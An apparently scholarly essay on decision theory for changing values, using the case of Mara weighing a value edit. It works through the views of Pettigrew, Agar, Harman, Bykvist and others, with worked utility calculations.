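For people, the most important exception is probably goals about their own goals. Bostrom's example is someone who decides to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake, though she doesn't particularly like children now. She may want to become a person who cares about someone like that, or she may want the experience and role of being a parent, and the change in her goals comes with them. In both cases she is choosing by her present values. Bostrom also thinks people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are.

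Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values seriousness and sees no point in frivolity, but would like to value frivolity a little more. His friend Gail has the balance about right, and he is sure he would become more like her if they spent more time together. It seems rational for him to spend that time with her. If Mara has long wished she cared more about mathematics, and fulfilling that wish is worth 3 points to her, the value of the edited life rises from 3 to 6 and she should accept the edit.

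Pettigrew doesn't think such wishes can settle every case, because a person's wishes about her values often change along with the values. Someone who is happy to be childless and happy to feel that way may become a parent who is glad to be one and glad to feel that way. Her earlier and later wishes about her values then conflict, as the values themselves do. Pettigrew also doubts that a wish about a value should always take priority over the value. If Mara loves her friends and wishes she didn't, she could resolve the conflict by getting rid of the wish.

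### Pod people and old friends

The philosopher Nicholas Agar uses present values to argue against some changes to human beings. He accepts moderate enhancement, which improves people's abilities to levels within or close to the current human range. But he rejects radical enhancement, which would take them far beyond that range, for instance to an intellect much greater than Einstein's. One of his reasons is that radical enhancement would make people stop caring about things they now value.

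Agar illustrates this with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over human beings. According to a review of his *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the resulting "pod people" keep their memories but lose the capacity for love, ambition, desire and faith. They think life is much better this way and try to convert everyone else. Davies reports in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* that Agar doesn't think being a pod person is objectively bad. He still thinks it would be a mistake for a human to become one, even if she knew she would be glad afterwards and never want the change undone.

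Agar says that some things that are valuable to humans might not be valuable to other species, and that humans should judge enhancements by human values. Davies thinks the reference to species is unnecessary. He imagines a young radical who is afraid of growing up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. There is nothing inhuman about ruthless capitalism, but she has a reason to resist becoming a capitalist, or at least to make it harder for her older self to act like one. But becoming a pod person might not be so bad for someone whose emotions have only made him miserable. In both examples, what matters is how important the value is to the person who holds it.

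Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, also doubts that universal human values can support Agar's argument. People disagree deeply about what matters, and wanting to escape human limitations may be as human as any other desire. Mara's edit wouldn't give her superhuman abilities, so only the personal version of the argument applies to her.

Davies supports that version with an idea from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a "conservative bias" towards valuable things that already exist. Cohen thought that even if someone could destroy a beautiful statue and use the material to make a better one, there would still be a reason to leave the original alone. Davies finds this idea most convincing when applied to relationships. A person who drops her friends when she meets wittier ones was never much of a friend. People who want companionship usually want it from a particular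 person, partly because of what the two have been through together.

Mara's friends may be no cleverer or kinder than others she could make, but she has known them since school. If that is why she is loyal to them, her loyalty is already included in the difference between her 5 and her 3, so she can't count it again as an argument against the edit.

Davies thinks the conservative bias gives people a reason to refuse a change in their values, but that large enough benefits can outweigh it. Agar worries only about radical enhancements, which have the largest benefits. Some people also don't think of their relationships as central to who they are, and others dislike who they are and would welcome the change.

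Davies also questions Agar's predictions about what greater intelligence would do to a couple. Agar expects that if only one partner enhanced, the two would become more like an adult and a child, and that if both did, their interests would probably diverge. Davies replies that someone who outgrew Bach would probably still love music, and that very clever people enjoy food, sport, sex and travel like everyone else. This reply doesn't help Mara, because her edit would weaken her affection for her friends directly, not as a predicted side effect of greater intelligence.

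Davies explains why this matters by distinguishing indirect from direct changes in attitude. Agar also argues that people who no longer aged would become terrified of accidents and stop going out, since they would have so many more years to lose. Davies replies that even if this is true, they would still love their partners. The longer they stayed at home, the more they would miss company, and eventually they would go out. This change is indirect. In a direct change, a person stops seeing her partner as worth the trouble and has no motive left to repair the relationship. An edit that made Mara afraid of crowds might keep her away from her friends for a while, but the edit she is considering would also remove her reason to go back.

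An anonymous reviewer suggested to Davies that such changes are bad only because they are sudden, since people often accept it when a couple drifts apart over several years. Davies disagrees, and describes a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics. Over the years their marriage turns into a convenient arrangement for impressing voters, and they look back on their early love as naive. The change is gradual and neither regrets it. But Davies thinks that if they had seen it coming at the start, they would have had strong reasons to prevent it.

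### Whether present values rule out growth

If present values decide everything, a child who loves being a child has a reason never to grow up. Agar considers a "Peter Pan" pill that would stop a child's values from maturing, and thinks taking it would be unwise. He admits that growing up is a little tragic because people lose interest in things they used to love, but he thinks the loss is worth it because an adult's values are stable enough to build a life on. Endless enhancement would take that stability away. Davies agrees that stability is valuable but doesn't see why it has to begin at what people now call adulthood. He compares repeated enhancement to walking along a beach that gets slightly better the further one goes. Most people would eventually decide they had gone far enough and sit down, even though the spot was somewhat arbitrary.

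An adult would give these reasons, but the child may not care about stability at all. If so, the child's present values favour the pill, and anyone who thinks the child should refuse it must be relying on something other than those values.

Pettigrew makes a broader version of this complaint in an essay on OUPblog. He thinks many ways of valuing things are legitimate, including some very different from his own. If he gave less weight to a future self the more its values differed from his, he would never choose to become anyone very different, and would be "stuck in a small circle" of his current values. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* reviewer points out that Romans who feared the early Christians and white southerners who defended segregation also thought that change threatened their deepest values, and wonders whether Agar is in a similar position.

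One reply is that a choice can be rational without being right. A committed segregationist who refuses an edit that would cure his racism may be choosing consistently with what he cares about. We can condemn his values without finding any mistake in his reasoning. But this reply fails to give him a reason to change, even though he is the person who most needs one.

Blackford is more hopeful. He thinks people probably have no alternative to acting on their current desires and values, partly because he doubts that any values have authority over everyone regardless of what they want. But these values usually include some openness to change, even in the values themselves. Children generally want to become adults, although they have some sense that their priorities will be different. People train as doctors, join the army and start families knowing that this will change them. They would have a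 decisive reason to refuse such changes only if they valued keeping their values exactly as they are, and few people do.

Mara can act only on motives she already has. If she accepts the edit for the sake of her future self, she does so because she already cares about her future self. This doesn't show which way she should choose. Someone who cared only about satisfying her later self would accept the edit, and she too would be acting on her present values. To decide, Mara has to work out how open she is to changing in this way. If changing in this way is worth less than 2 points to her, she should still decline.

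Sarah Moss raised a similar point with Pettigrew, suggesting that a person's present utilities may already include whatever weight she wants to give her values at other times, so there is no further problem to solve. Pettigrew agrees that this would follow if utilities only summarized her preferences. But he thinks they measure something real that she values at a given time, and that she must still decide how far to be guided by what she values now.

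Blackford doesn't think ordinary openness is enough to justify radical enhancement. Someone who wants to be a doctor has met doctors and has some idea of which of her current values she will lose. Nobody has ever been radically enhanced, so there are no role models, mentors or self-help books. He calls the result "doubly unknown", because it would transform people, and in a way that no one has yet observed. Using a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard, he treats training as a doctor as an aspiration, and radical enhancement as more like a young American's trip to Europe to "find herself", only much riskier. He takes this as a reason to hesitate and proceed in small steps, but not as a reason never to do it.

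By this test, Mara's edit is closer to an aspiration, because other mathematicians have already lived much as she would. An edit towards something no human has ever cared about would be an adventure. Being open to change in general gives her little reason to accept that edit, because it supports thousands of others equally well.

### The trip at ninety

Judging by present values also seems to give the wrong answer in some much less dramatic cases. Pettigrew imagines Erik, whose pension scheme offers him an all-expenses-paid trip to a theme park full of frightening rides when he is ninety, if he pays an extra £50 this month. Erik loves such rides now but probably won't by then. The trip would be a bargain if only his present tastes counted, but he obviously shouldn't buy it.

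A defender of present values can agree. Erik likes the rides because they thrill him. He has never wanted to ride a roller coaster while hating every minute, which is what he would get under the scheme. Once he describes that outcome properly, it has a low value by his present preferences.

This reply works because only some wants depend on the person continuing to have them. Pettigrew's essay also describes someone deciding whether to make an unchangeable will that leaves everything to a health charity in very poor areas of the world. He expects to become more right-wing as he gets older and to wish he hadn't signed. He now abhors his future self's opinions and doesn't think he should give them full weight. He wants the money to help people whether or not he goes on wanting it to. Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman who expects to lose his ideals raises the same issue. So if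 both men judge by their present values, Erik can have reason to refuse the ticket while the man considering the will is still free to sign it.

Mara can use the same test by asking which of the things she would lose matter to her only while she enjoys them. If she values evenings with her friends only because they are fun, and her proofs would be just as fun, she loses very little by the edit. If she wants her friends to have someone they can call at three in the morning, that want doesn't depend on her continuing to feel it. Her 3 for the edited life already includes the pleasure she would take in mathematics, so the 2-point shortfall must come from things she doesn't value only for pleasure.

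### Tastes that never change

Some economists go much further and deny that people's basic values change at all. Economists usually attribute addiction and the effects of advertising to changing tastes, but in 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker tried to explain both while assuming that tastes stay the same. Pettigrew calls a general version of this proposal the Unchanging Utility Solution. If it worked, Mara wouldn't have to choose between two sets of values, because she would only ever have one.

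He begins with a case where the idea is plausible. On Monday, a friend offers to bring him ice cream on Friday. He prefers lemon sorbet early in the week and dark chocolate by the end of it, so he should ask for chocolate. His values don't change during the week, because he wants a pleasant taste throughout and only the flavour that provides it changes. Pettigrew's brother once refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then end up eating it, and he hated it. This is funny because he dislikes the unpleasant taste, and broccoli wouldn't have one if he learned to like it. Erik's ticket is the same kind of case.

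It is harder to say what stays the same when someone's values seem to change more deeply. Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who is choosing between joining the police and working as a conservation officer. She currently values conformity a little more than directing her own work. In the police she would have hardly any freedom to direct it, but she would probably come to value conformity much more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. Pettigrew thinks the best candidate for something she values throughout is getting whatever she endorses at the time. Applying the proposal would then mean measuring how far she has what she endorses at each moment of her life and combining the results, perhaps by adding them up.

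Pettigrew gives two objections. The first is about Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While she is writing it, she will care a great deal about having finished a book and very little about the process. Once it is finished, she will stop caring about having written it. She therefore never has what she wants when she wants it. Since the proposal counts only how much she values each moment at that moment, it gives no weight to the finished book. But it is surely rational to work towards something one values now, even if one won't value it later. The proposal could instead count how much she values her whole life at each moment. Pettigrew would accept this version, but it amounts to combining the values of different selves, which is his own solution.

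His second objection is that the proposal makes it too easy to change one's values. Aneri would have to join the police, however much it changed her, just because she would end up slightly better satisfied. Mara would probably have to accept her edit too. The proposal requires a single scale for how well a life satisfies the person living it. If the edited Mara scored 10 on that scale and the unedited Mara scored 5, the proposal would strongly favor the edit.

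An even simpler edit would then score higher. If Mara cared only about counting the tiles in her kitchen, she could have everything she wanted every day. This is also the chess program's solution. A person who scores each moment by the values she will have at that moment plans like the hedonistic agent, and her best plan is to want whatever is easiest to get. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something on these terms. If Mara would stop caring about her friends as soon as something more satisfying became available, it is hard to see in what sense she cares about them now.

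## Judging the edit by the values it would produce

If Mara accepts the edit, her present values will be gone by the evening. For decades afterward, each day will go well or badly for the edited Mara, who cares mostly about proofs. She will also know what her life is like, whereas the present Mara's 3 is a forecast. It seems reasonable to let the edited Mara judge, and her values favor accepting the edit by 10 to 1.

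### Reasons a person does not have yet

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that reasons a person expects to have later already count. Someone who will spend next summer in Italy will have a reason to speak Italian there. Nagel thinks this gives her a reason to start learning now, even if she doesn't feel like it. In his view, reasons are timeless, so it doesn't matter that the need for Italian lies in the future. If only present desires counted, she could have good reason today to start something she knows she will have good reason to stop tomorrow, which Nagel finds absurd.

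Nagel also imagines a person who wants, today, to eat a persimmon tomorrow, but who won't want it by then. If present desires were enough to give her a reason, she would have a reason to buy one. Nagel thinks buying it would clearly be irrational. Humeans, who hold that all of a person's reasons come from her current desires, don't accept this. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* argues that their view, properly understood, can explain both prudence and acting on a present desire about the future. Shemmer's *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* takes a middle position, on which future reasons sometimes have authority over present decisions.

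Even if Nagel is right, his argument gives the edited Mara's reasons less weight than it seems to. The trip to Italy is going to happen, but the edited Mara's reasons will exist only if the present Mara chooses the edit. Someone who has booked the trip has a reason to learn Italian, but the fact that she would need Italian if she went is not a reason to book. If a fault in Mara's software were going to shift her values towards mathematics next March whatever she did, Nagel's argument would apply directly. She might then start building up a mathematics library, but the argument wouldn't settle whether she should cause such a fault herself.

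### "I'll be glad I did it"

People use an everyday version of this idea when they go for a run because they expect to be glad afterwards. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires*, Harman (2009) describes deciding one evening whether to work on that paper or see a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. This seems like good reasoning, but some very bad reasoning has the same form.

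In an example Pettigrew adapts from her, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus that would give any child she conceived now an extremely high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the virus and the risk will be gone, but she will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm. If Deborah conceives now, she will love the child she has and won't wish she had had another one instead. She will be glad she conceived when she did, even though she should obviously have waited.

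Harman doesn't think that love has clouded the later Deborah's judgment. In her own example, a girl has a child at fourteen. Years later, the mother may accept that things would have gone much better if she had waited, and that she would have loved the other child too, but still prefer things as they are because she loves this child. Harman thinks that preference is entirely reasonable, though it wasn't before she conceived, since there was nobody yet to love. So what is reasonable for a person to prefer can change even if she has learned nothing and become no better at judging. Harman makes the same argument about parents who decide against a cochlear implant for a deaf baby, but there she has to assume that being deaf is worse than being able to hear, which is much more controversial. Pettigrew disagrees with her about the literature on disability but agrees that Deborah should wait.

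Harman still thinks she was right to stay in and work. Working on the paper really was the better option, and that is why she would be glad and also why she should do it. Her gladness was evidence. It stops being good evidence when something else would produce it, and she gives a partial list of what can go wrong:

- The gladness would be unreasonable.
- It would rest on misleading evidence, as when an explorer wrongly thinks she has made a discovery that was worth the expense.
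- It would come from love for someone.
- It would come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

The last of these applies to Mara. The edited Mara would look at an unedited version of herself, still spending her evenings with people from school, and find it hard to imagine wanting that life. Harman's closest example is joining the army reserves in peacetime. Harman likes her tendency to challenge authority and doesn't mind what others would call her laziness. The reserves would make her tougher and more respectful, and she would come to value those traits. She concludes that "I'll be glad I did it" is a poor argument for joining, though she admits this is less obvious than in the case of the fourteen-year-old. She seems to be right, because before relying on the argument she would need some reason to think her later opinion of toughness was better than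 her present one.

Harman considers and rejects the rule of choosing whichever option you would later prefer more strongly. Such a rule would favor Mara's edit, because the edited Mara would prefer her own life by 9 points (10 to 1), while an unedited Mara would prefer hers by only 2 (5 to 3). Harman's counterexample is a mother of four who is happy in her career and her family but only just making ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, and she knows she shouldn't have one. If she did, she would love the child and find the thought of its not existing unbearable. If she didn't, she would be mildly glad to have been sensible. Love produces stronger preferences than prudence does, so following the rule would lead her to have the child.

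Pettigrew is harsher than Harman and calls this reasoning "always deeply mistaken". It leaves out what the person values now, and he thinks it also compares the wrong numbers. When Mara predicts that she will be glad of the edit, she is comparing the 10 that the edited Mara would give the edited life with the 1 she would give the unedited life. But if Mara declines, the edited Mara will never exist, so she can't be disappointed. The useful comparison is between how each life would seem to the person living it, which is 10 for the edited life and 5 for the unedited one, assuming both numbers are on the same scale.

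Harman and Pettigrew disagree less than they seem to. Harman claims only that being glad of a choice is usually a sign that it was right, not that it makes the choice right. Pettigrew objects to treating that sign as the reason for the choice. Both would accept someone's decision to go for a run if she had often been glad of it before and her evenings really had gone better when she went.

### Two later selves

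So far, "post-edit values" has meant the values Mara would have if she accepted the edit. But if she declines, her later self will have kept her old values and will be glad she did. The advice to do what her later self would approve of therefore supports whichever option she is going to take. Her choice is self-endorsing, meaning that the resulting self approves of whichever option she took.

Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's examples, has the opposite problem. She has been planning a novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards above the quality of the finished book, so she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same, and she will wish she had written it because she will know the book would have met them. Her choice is self-frustrating because she will regret either option. The table compares the two cases, with invented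 numbers for Cheragh.

| Who is judging | Doing it | Not doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mara, after the edit | 10 | 1 |
| Mara, after declining | 3 | 5 |
| Cheragh, after writing the novel | 5 | 6 |
| Cheragh, after not writing it | 8 | 3 |

*Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist, 2006) discusses a similar dilemma about marriage. A person knows that if she marries she will prefer to be single, and that if she stays single she will prefer to be married. Bykvist argues that the prudent choice depends on how she would feel about each life while leading it, and that how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant. Cheragh should therefore compare the table's 5 for writing, once she has written the novel, with its 3 for not writing, once she has left it unwritten. She can ignore the 6 and the 8. If the scales match, she should write the book and put up with wishing she hadn't.

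A second paper, *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007), explains why he ignores the other numbers. He starts with two principles that both sound right. The first is that a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while leading it. The second is that one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led. He then describes someone choosing between two lives, A and B. If she led A, she would feel neutral about it (0) and dislike the thought of B (−2). If she led B, she would like both lives, but A slightly more (8 for A and 6 for B). She would prefer A either way, so by the second principle A is better for her. But by the first principle only B is good for her, since she would like B while leading it and feel neutral about A while leading A. The principles therefore conflict, because a life that isn't good for her can't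 be better than one that is.

Bykvist gives up the second principle, and a simpler case shows why. A person might hate both lives equally if she led the first (−20 each) and love both equally if she led the second (20 each). She would be indifferent between them whichever one she led, but she should clearly choose the second. Bykvist argues that preferences for the other life don't need to be counted separately as regret, because the numbers measure how a person feels about her life as a whole, including any regret in it. Cheragh's 5 is already lower than it would have been if she were proud of the book.

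Harman leaves open a principle that would conflict with this answer. If a person will reasonably prefer to have done something whether or not she does it, then perhaps she should do it. Pettigrew offers a counterexample. Pill A makes people love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more. Pill B makes them hate lemon sorbet and hate the chocolate slightly less. A diner can order one of two menus, pill A followed by sorbet or pill B followed by chocolate. Either way, she will prefer chocolate to sorbet, and only the second menu includes chocolate. Pettigrew thinks it is obvious that she should order the first and enjoy her sorbet.

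He is right about the menu, but the example is less decisive than it looks. After pill A, the diner wishes she were eating chocolate with her present taste for it, not that she had taken pill B and been served something she hated. If she compared the two whole evenings, she would probably be happy with the one she had. Bykvist's cases avoid this problem because they are about whole lives, though they are harder to judge confidently.

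For Mara, Bykvist's method gives 10 against 5 and favours the edit, but it needs a common scale and a single set of values for each life, and she has neither. If she would like one life while living it and dislike the other, she could do without the common scale and would only need to know where liking turns into disliking, but she would like both. Bykvist also assumes, for simplicity, that a person feels the same way about her life from beginning to end. Mara's edited life would include the years before the edit, when she cared more about her friends than about mathematics and would have rated that life at 3. His model doesn't account for those years, and Mara is trying to decide whether they should count.

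### When later values deserve trust

People should sometimes give weight now to opinions they will hold later. Suppose a forecaster is certain that by tomorrow she will be 70% confident of rain on Saturday. She should be 70% confident now, because tomorrow she will have seen everything she has seen today and more. If she thinks she is equally likely to be 60% or 70% confident tomorrow, she should be 65% confident now. This is the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed for beliefs.

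Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes a version for desires. He suggests that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decisions. As the blog post *Regrets?* (2009) puts it, how much a person desires something now should match how much she expects to desire it later. Tastes can still change, as Pettigrew's do between lemon sorbet and chocolate, but a person shouldn't want a banana for tomorrow's lunch if she knows that by tomorrow morning she will want an orange instead.

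Cheragh can't obey Piaf, since she foresees regret whatever she does. Mara could obey it by either accepting or declining the edit. Harman points out that the principle applies only after a person has decided, because until then she can't predict which preference she will have. It therefore can't help Mara decide, though it might make her feel better about a decision she has already made.

The principle works well when the later self has learned something. Pettigrew imagines Effie, who is twenty and indifferent about joining the army. By thirty, she will either value an army career highly or think very little of it, and she considers the two equally likely. He treats her values as opinions about what is really worthwhile, and he assigns her two possible later selves ratings of 8.2 and 1.8 for enlisting. The average is 5, which is also her rating now. She can use either her present values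 or her expected later ones and get the same result, because her present rating already takes the later ones into account.

Deferring to one's later self fails when that self is merely different. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know from experience that in ten minutes she will be convinced she is floating in outer space, but that gives her no reason to believe it now. An obvious repair is to defer only to later opinions that are rational and rationally reached. Pettigrew thinks this is still too strong. In his example, Franklin can commit part of his pension to either health or educational charities. He now prefers health, but he expects to shift towards education as he ages, as he has seen friends and relatives do. He considers both preferences reasonable and sees nothing wrong with moving gradually from one to the other. He still has no reason to switch today, because his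 later self won't know anything about health charities that he doesn't already know.

The blog post *Desire Reflection* makes the condition precise by showing that the principle for desires follows from the one for beliefs, as long as the later desire is a rational response to new information. Most of the change in Mara's values would not be such a response. The edit would alter her values directly, and the change would be the same whether mathematics turned out to be wonderful or dreary. She would then learn a good deal from living the new life, and what she learned should interest the present Mara. For example, she might discover that her old friends cope well without her. If the present Mara knew this, she might raise her 3 to a 4. But no such discovery explains the rest of the gap to 10, which exists because the edited Mara judges lives by a different standard.

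Cheragh may have more reason to listen to her later self. If writing a novel taught her to see flaws that she can't see now, her later self would be a better critic, and the verdict she expects from that critic should already lower her opinion of the book. Her two regrets would then deserve different treatment, because if she never wrote the novel, she would regret losing a book she had overrated. She might still write it to become a better critic.

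A person can learn from people who have already changed without adopting their values. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, defends relying on what mothers say about motherhood, but considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they will be thinking about how glad they are that their children exist. More specific questions would help. A mother's love for her child affects her report of how much she slept in the first year much less than it affects her answer to whether it was all worth it. Surveys that ask people only whether they regret a change are open to the same objection.

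### Approval that comes with the edit

Harman mentions a drug that, like Paul's lobotomy, would make people content with its effects. It would warp a person's perceptions and lead her to make terrible choices, and she would be glad she had taken it. An upload's editor wouldn't need to warp anyone's perceptions to do this. If a passion for mathematics can be written in, satisfaction with the edit presumably can be too. The editor could add the same satisfaction to an edit that made Mara count her kitchen tiles, and she would be just as grateful for that edit.

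An edited person's approval is worthless as evidence if the editor wrote it in. Suppose Mara starts with a credence of 0.5 that an edit is good, by whatever standard turns out to be right. If people approve of 90% of good edits and 30% of bad ones, then learning that an edited person approves should raise her credence to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. If the editor has written in approval, so that people approve of 99% of edits whether they are good or bad, her credence should stay at 0.5. Regret would still be informative. If an upload regretted an edit designed to make her approve of it, Mara would have a very good reason to refuse that edit.

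The editor doesn't have to intend any of this. Even if the specification for Mara's edit doesn't mention approval, someone who cares far more about mathematics than about her friends will naturally approve of having become that person. Her thinking needn't be faulty, since loving mathematics isn't unreasonable and she wouldn't be relying on any false belief. Her approval is weak evidence simply because it would follow from the new values whether or not acquiring them was a good idea. Her judgment would be better evidence on matters that the edit left alone. If it didn't touch her concern for honesty, for instance, and she later found that she had begun lying to her friends to avoid seeing them, her discomfort would be useful evidence for the present Mara.

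One defense of the written-in approval is that, on some theories of well-being, a life is good because one gets what one wants. The edited Mara's satisfaction would then be the benefit itself and wouldn't need to be evidence of anything. But those theories have to count the tile counter's satisfaction as a benefit too, unless they restrict which wants count. Many do, and Bykvist allows for this by assuming that the attitudes in his model have already passed whatever test a theory sets, such as being rational, autonomous and authentic. It is unclear whether values that arrived through an edit could pass a test of autonomy. One could instead say that proofs are objectively more worthwhile than tiles, but then the later self's approval is no longer what justifies the edit.

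Governments face a similar problem with nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing any options, such as putting healthy dishes at the top of a cafeteria menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people it affects would judge themselves better off afterwards. L. A. Paul and Sunstein later noticed that this test goes wrong when the nudge changes people's values, as *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) explains. If a government nudged a contentedly childless person into adopting, and he came to love the child, he would be glad of the nudge. The nudge would pass the test, even though the government had pushed him towards something he didn't want and changed what he wanted in the process.

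Asking people both before and after the nudge would deal with that case, but not with another that Pettigrew describes. Before deciding, a man rates the parent's life at 128 and the childless life at 120. He will keep those ratings if he remains childless, but if he adopts, he will rate the parent's life at 12 and the childless life at 8. He would prefer the parent's life both before and after adopting, so the revised test allows the nudge. But the nudge would take him from a life he would rate at 120 while living it to one he would rate at 12.

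Pettigrew's alternative test still applies both before and after, but it uses a weighted average of the ratings that a person's earlier and later selves give each life. Suppose the man gives his present self three times as much weight as his future self. The parent's life then scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. The childless life scores 120, so the nudge is not legitimate, which seems right.

The test does less well with the contented childless person. In Pettigrew's numbers, he now rates the childless life at 12 and the parent's life at 8, but would rate the parent's life at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, the parent's life scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, well above 12, so Pettigrew concludes that the government may nudge him to adopt. Yet this kind of nudge is what made the original test look wrong. To block it, he would have to give his present self nearly 97% of the weight, or about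 99.7% if adopting led him to rate the parent's life at 1,280. An editor who can choose how enthusiastic people will be afterwards could therefore make almost any edit pass a test with fixed weights. Pettigrew does allow people to give less weight to a future self whose values are very different from their own. That would help, but the result would then depend heavily on how quickly the weight falls as values diverge.

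He also considers people who haven't settled how much weight to give their future selves. Many liberals think a person's goals are her own as long as she endorses them after reflecting on them and on how she got them. A parent who was nudged into adopting might well endorse her goals in this way, so Pettigrew concludes that this kind of autonomy can't explain what is wrong with the nudge. He thinks it is wrong because a government would be using its power to shape what its citizens want, as it would with party propaganda in schools. The same objection would apply to a company that ran an upload's hardware and edited her to be happy with its service. It wouldn't apply to Mara, who would choose the edit herself, but the edit would also produce her approval of it.

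## Weighing present and future values together

Mara can use both rows of her table. In a short 2021 summary of his view, Pettigrew describes himself as a collective of selves with different values at different times. His current self makes the decisions for now and will pass that power to the next. Those decisions affect his later selves, so he thinks he owes their values some weight, though he may give his current values a bit more. He may also owe something to past selves whose sacrifices put him where he is. Hume held a similar view, and so, on some readings, did the early Buddhists.

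### How the average works

Pettigrew calls his method the Aggregate Utility Solution. Mara would apply it in four steps:

1. She lists the ways things might turn out. Each of these states specifies what happens and also what she values at each time while it happens.
2. For each state, she writes down how much utility each self living in that state gives it.
3. She takes a weighted average of those utilities, with weights that add up to 1. This is the state's aggregate utility.
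4. For each option, she multiplies the aggregate utility of each state by her present credence that the option will lead to it, and adds up the results.

She should then choose the option with the highest total.

Mara's numbers match the ones Pettigrew gives Aneri, who might join the police. Suppose Mara ignores her past selves, gives her present self a weight of a, and gives her later self the rest. If she declines the edit, both selves rate the unedited life at 5, so its aggregate utility is 5 whatever a is. If she accepts, her present self rates the edited life at 3 and her later self rates it at 10. She should therefore accept if

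3a + 10(1 − a) > 5,

which is true when a is less than 5/7, or about 0.71. With equal weights the edited life scores 6.5 and she should accept. If she gives her present self 0.8, it scores 4.4 and she should decline. If she also counts her past selves, who shared her present values, the edited self needs more than 2/7 of the total weight.

The calculation leaves out the edited Mara's rating of 1 for the unedited life, because no edited Mara lives in that state. When a is 1, Mara judges by her present values alone, and when a is 0, she makes Bykvist's comparison of 10 against 5.

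In the last step, Mara accounts for uncertainty about her later values. Suppose she sets a at 0.6 and has a credence of 0.2 that the edited self will be disappointed and rate her life at 4. The edited life scores 3.4 if she is disappointed and 5.8 otherwise. Its expected aggregate utility is 0.8 × 5.8 + 0.2 × 3.4 = 5.32, so she should still accept.

Only the utilities need averaging, because a rational person's present credences already reflect what she knows about her later ones, by the reflection principle or something like it. Pettigrew compares her choice to deciding for a group. Everyone in the group wants the decision-maker to be right about the facts, so nobody can complain if she uses her own well-informed credences, but they can complain if she uses only her own utilities.

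It makes more sense to average numbers than to take a vote, because a vote between Mara's two selves would be a tie and would ignore how strongly each of them feels. Arrow's theorem also shows that, with three or more options, no way of combining rankings, including voting, satisfies all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

Pettigrew's case for weighted averages in particular rests on what he calls the principle of minimal mutilation, which says that a group's view shouldn't be further from its members' views than it has to be. Three friends rate going to the cinema at 3, 8 and 6, and playing darts at 6, 9 and 3. Group ratings of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts can't be right, because 6 and 4 would be closer to each friend's ratings. Pettigrew proves that any proposal other than a weighted average has this defect, if ordinary straight-line distance is the right measure of how far apart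 two people's ratings are. The result doesn't help Mara much. One of her selves rates the edited life at 3 and the other at 10, so it only rules out scores below 3 or above 10.

### Whether the two selves share a scale

Adding the present Mara's 3 to the edited Mara's 10 makes sense only if both numbers are on the same scale. Otherwise, as Pettigrew puts it, she is like someone who averages the Earth's temperature using Celsius for the northern hemisphere and Fahrenheit for the southern.

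If we double the edited Mara's utilities, from 10 and 1 to 20 and 2, they describe her choices just as well. But the condition for accepting becomes 3a + 20(1 − a) > 5, and the threshold for a rises from 5/7 to 15/17, or about 0.88. If Mara gives her present self a weight of 0.8, she should decline on the first scale and accept on the second.

The choice of zero point for the edited Mara's utilities also affects the result. If we subtract 6 from them, her 10 becomes a 4, and no weighting can raise the edited life above 5. In a group with a fixed membership, adding a constant to one member's utilities raises every option by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. But the edited Mara exists in only one of the two options, so the constant changes the value of that option alone.

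The usual way to measure a person's utilities is to see what risks she would take. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell 2023) gives an example in which the best outcome has utility 10 and the worst has 0. If someone is indifferent between a third outcome for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst, the third outcome has utility 7.5. Such gambles show how a person's utilities compare with each other, but the zero and unit of her scale are still arbitrary, so the gambles can't show how her utilities compare with anyone else's.

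Economists have long had this problem when comparing people, and Pettigrew goes through several of their solutions. John Harsanyi thought people could imagine being someone else and say, for instance, whether they would rather be Ben with a good job or Camille with a bad one. Mara would have to do this with her edited self, and Paul argues that she can't.

Another solution is the zero-one rule, which sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and everyone's best at 1. If Mara's two possible lives were the best and worst that either self could think of, the present Mara would rate the edited life at 0 and the edited Mara would rate it at 1. Its average would be 1 − a, against 1 for the unedited life, so she should decline if her present self had any weight. Pettigrew rejects the rule because of people like Michael, who keeps imaging ever worse tortures. Each new torture becomes the 0 on his scale,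 so the utility of a lemon ice cream rises merely because he has imagined something worse.

A third approach, from Jacob Ross's work on moral uncertainty, looks for two outcomes that each have the same value for the present and future selves. Aneri's liking for chocolate and vanilla ice cream will presumably not change when she joins the police, but this doesn't supply two such outcomes, because utilities apply to whole situations. Once she has joined, she can only eat chocolate ice cream as a police officer, and she will value being a police officer more than she used to. The difference in value between a day with chocolate and a day with vanilla may stay the same. That would give her present and future utilities a common unit, but she also needs a common zero.

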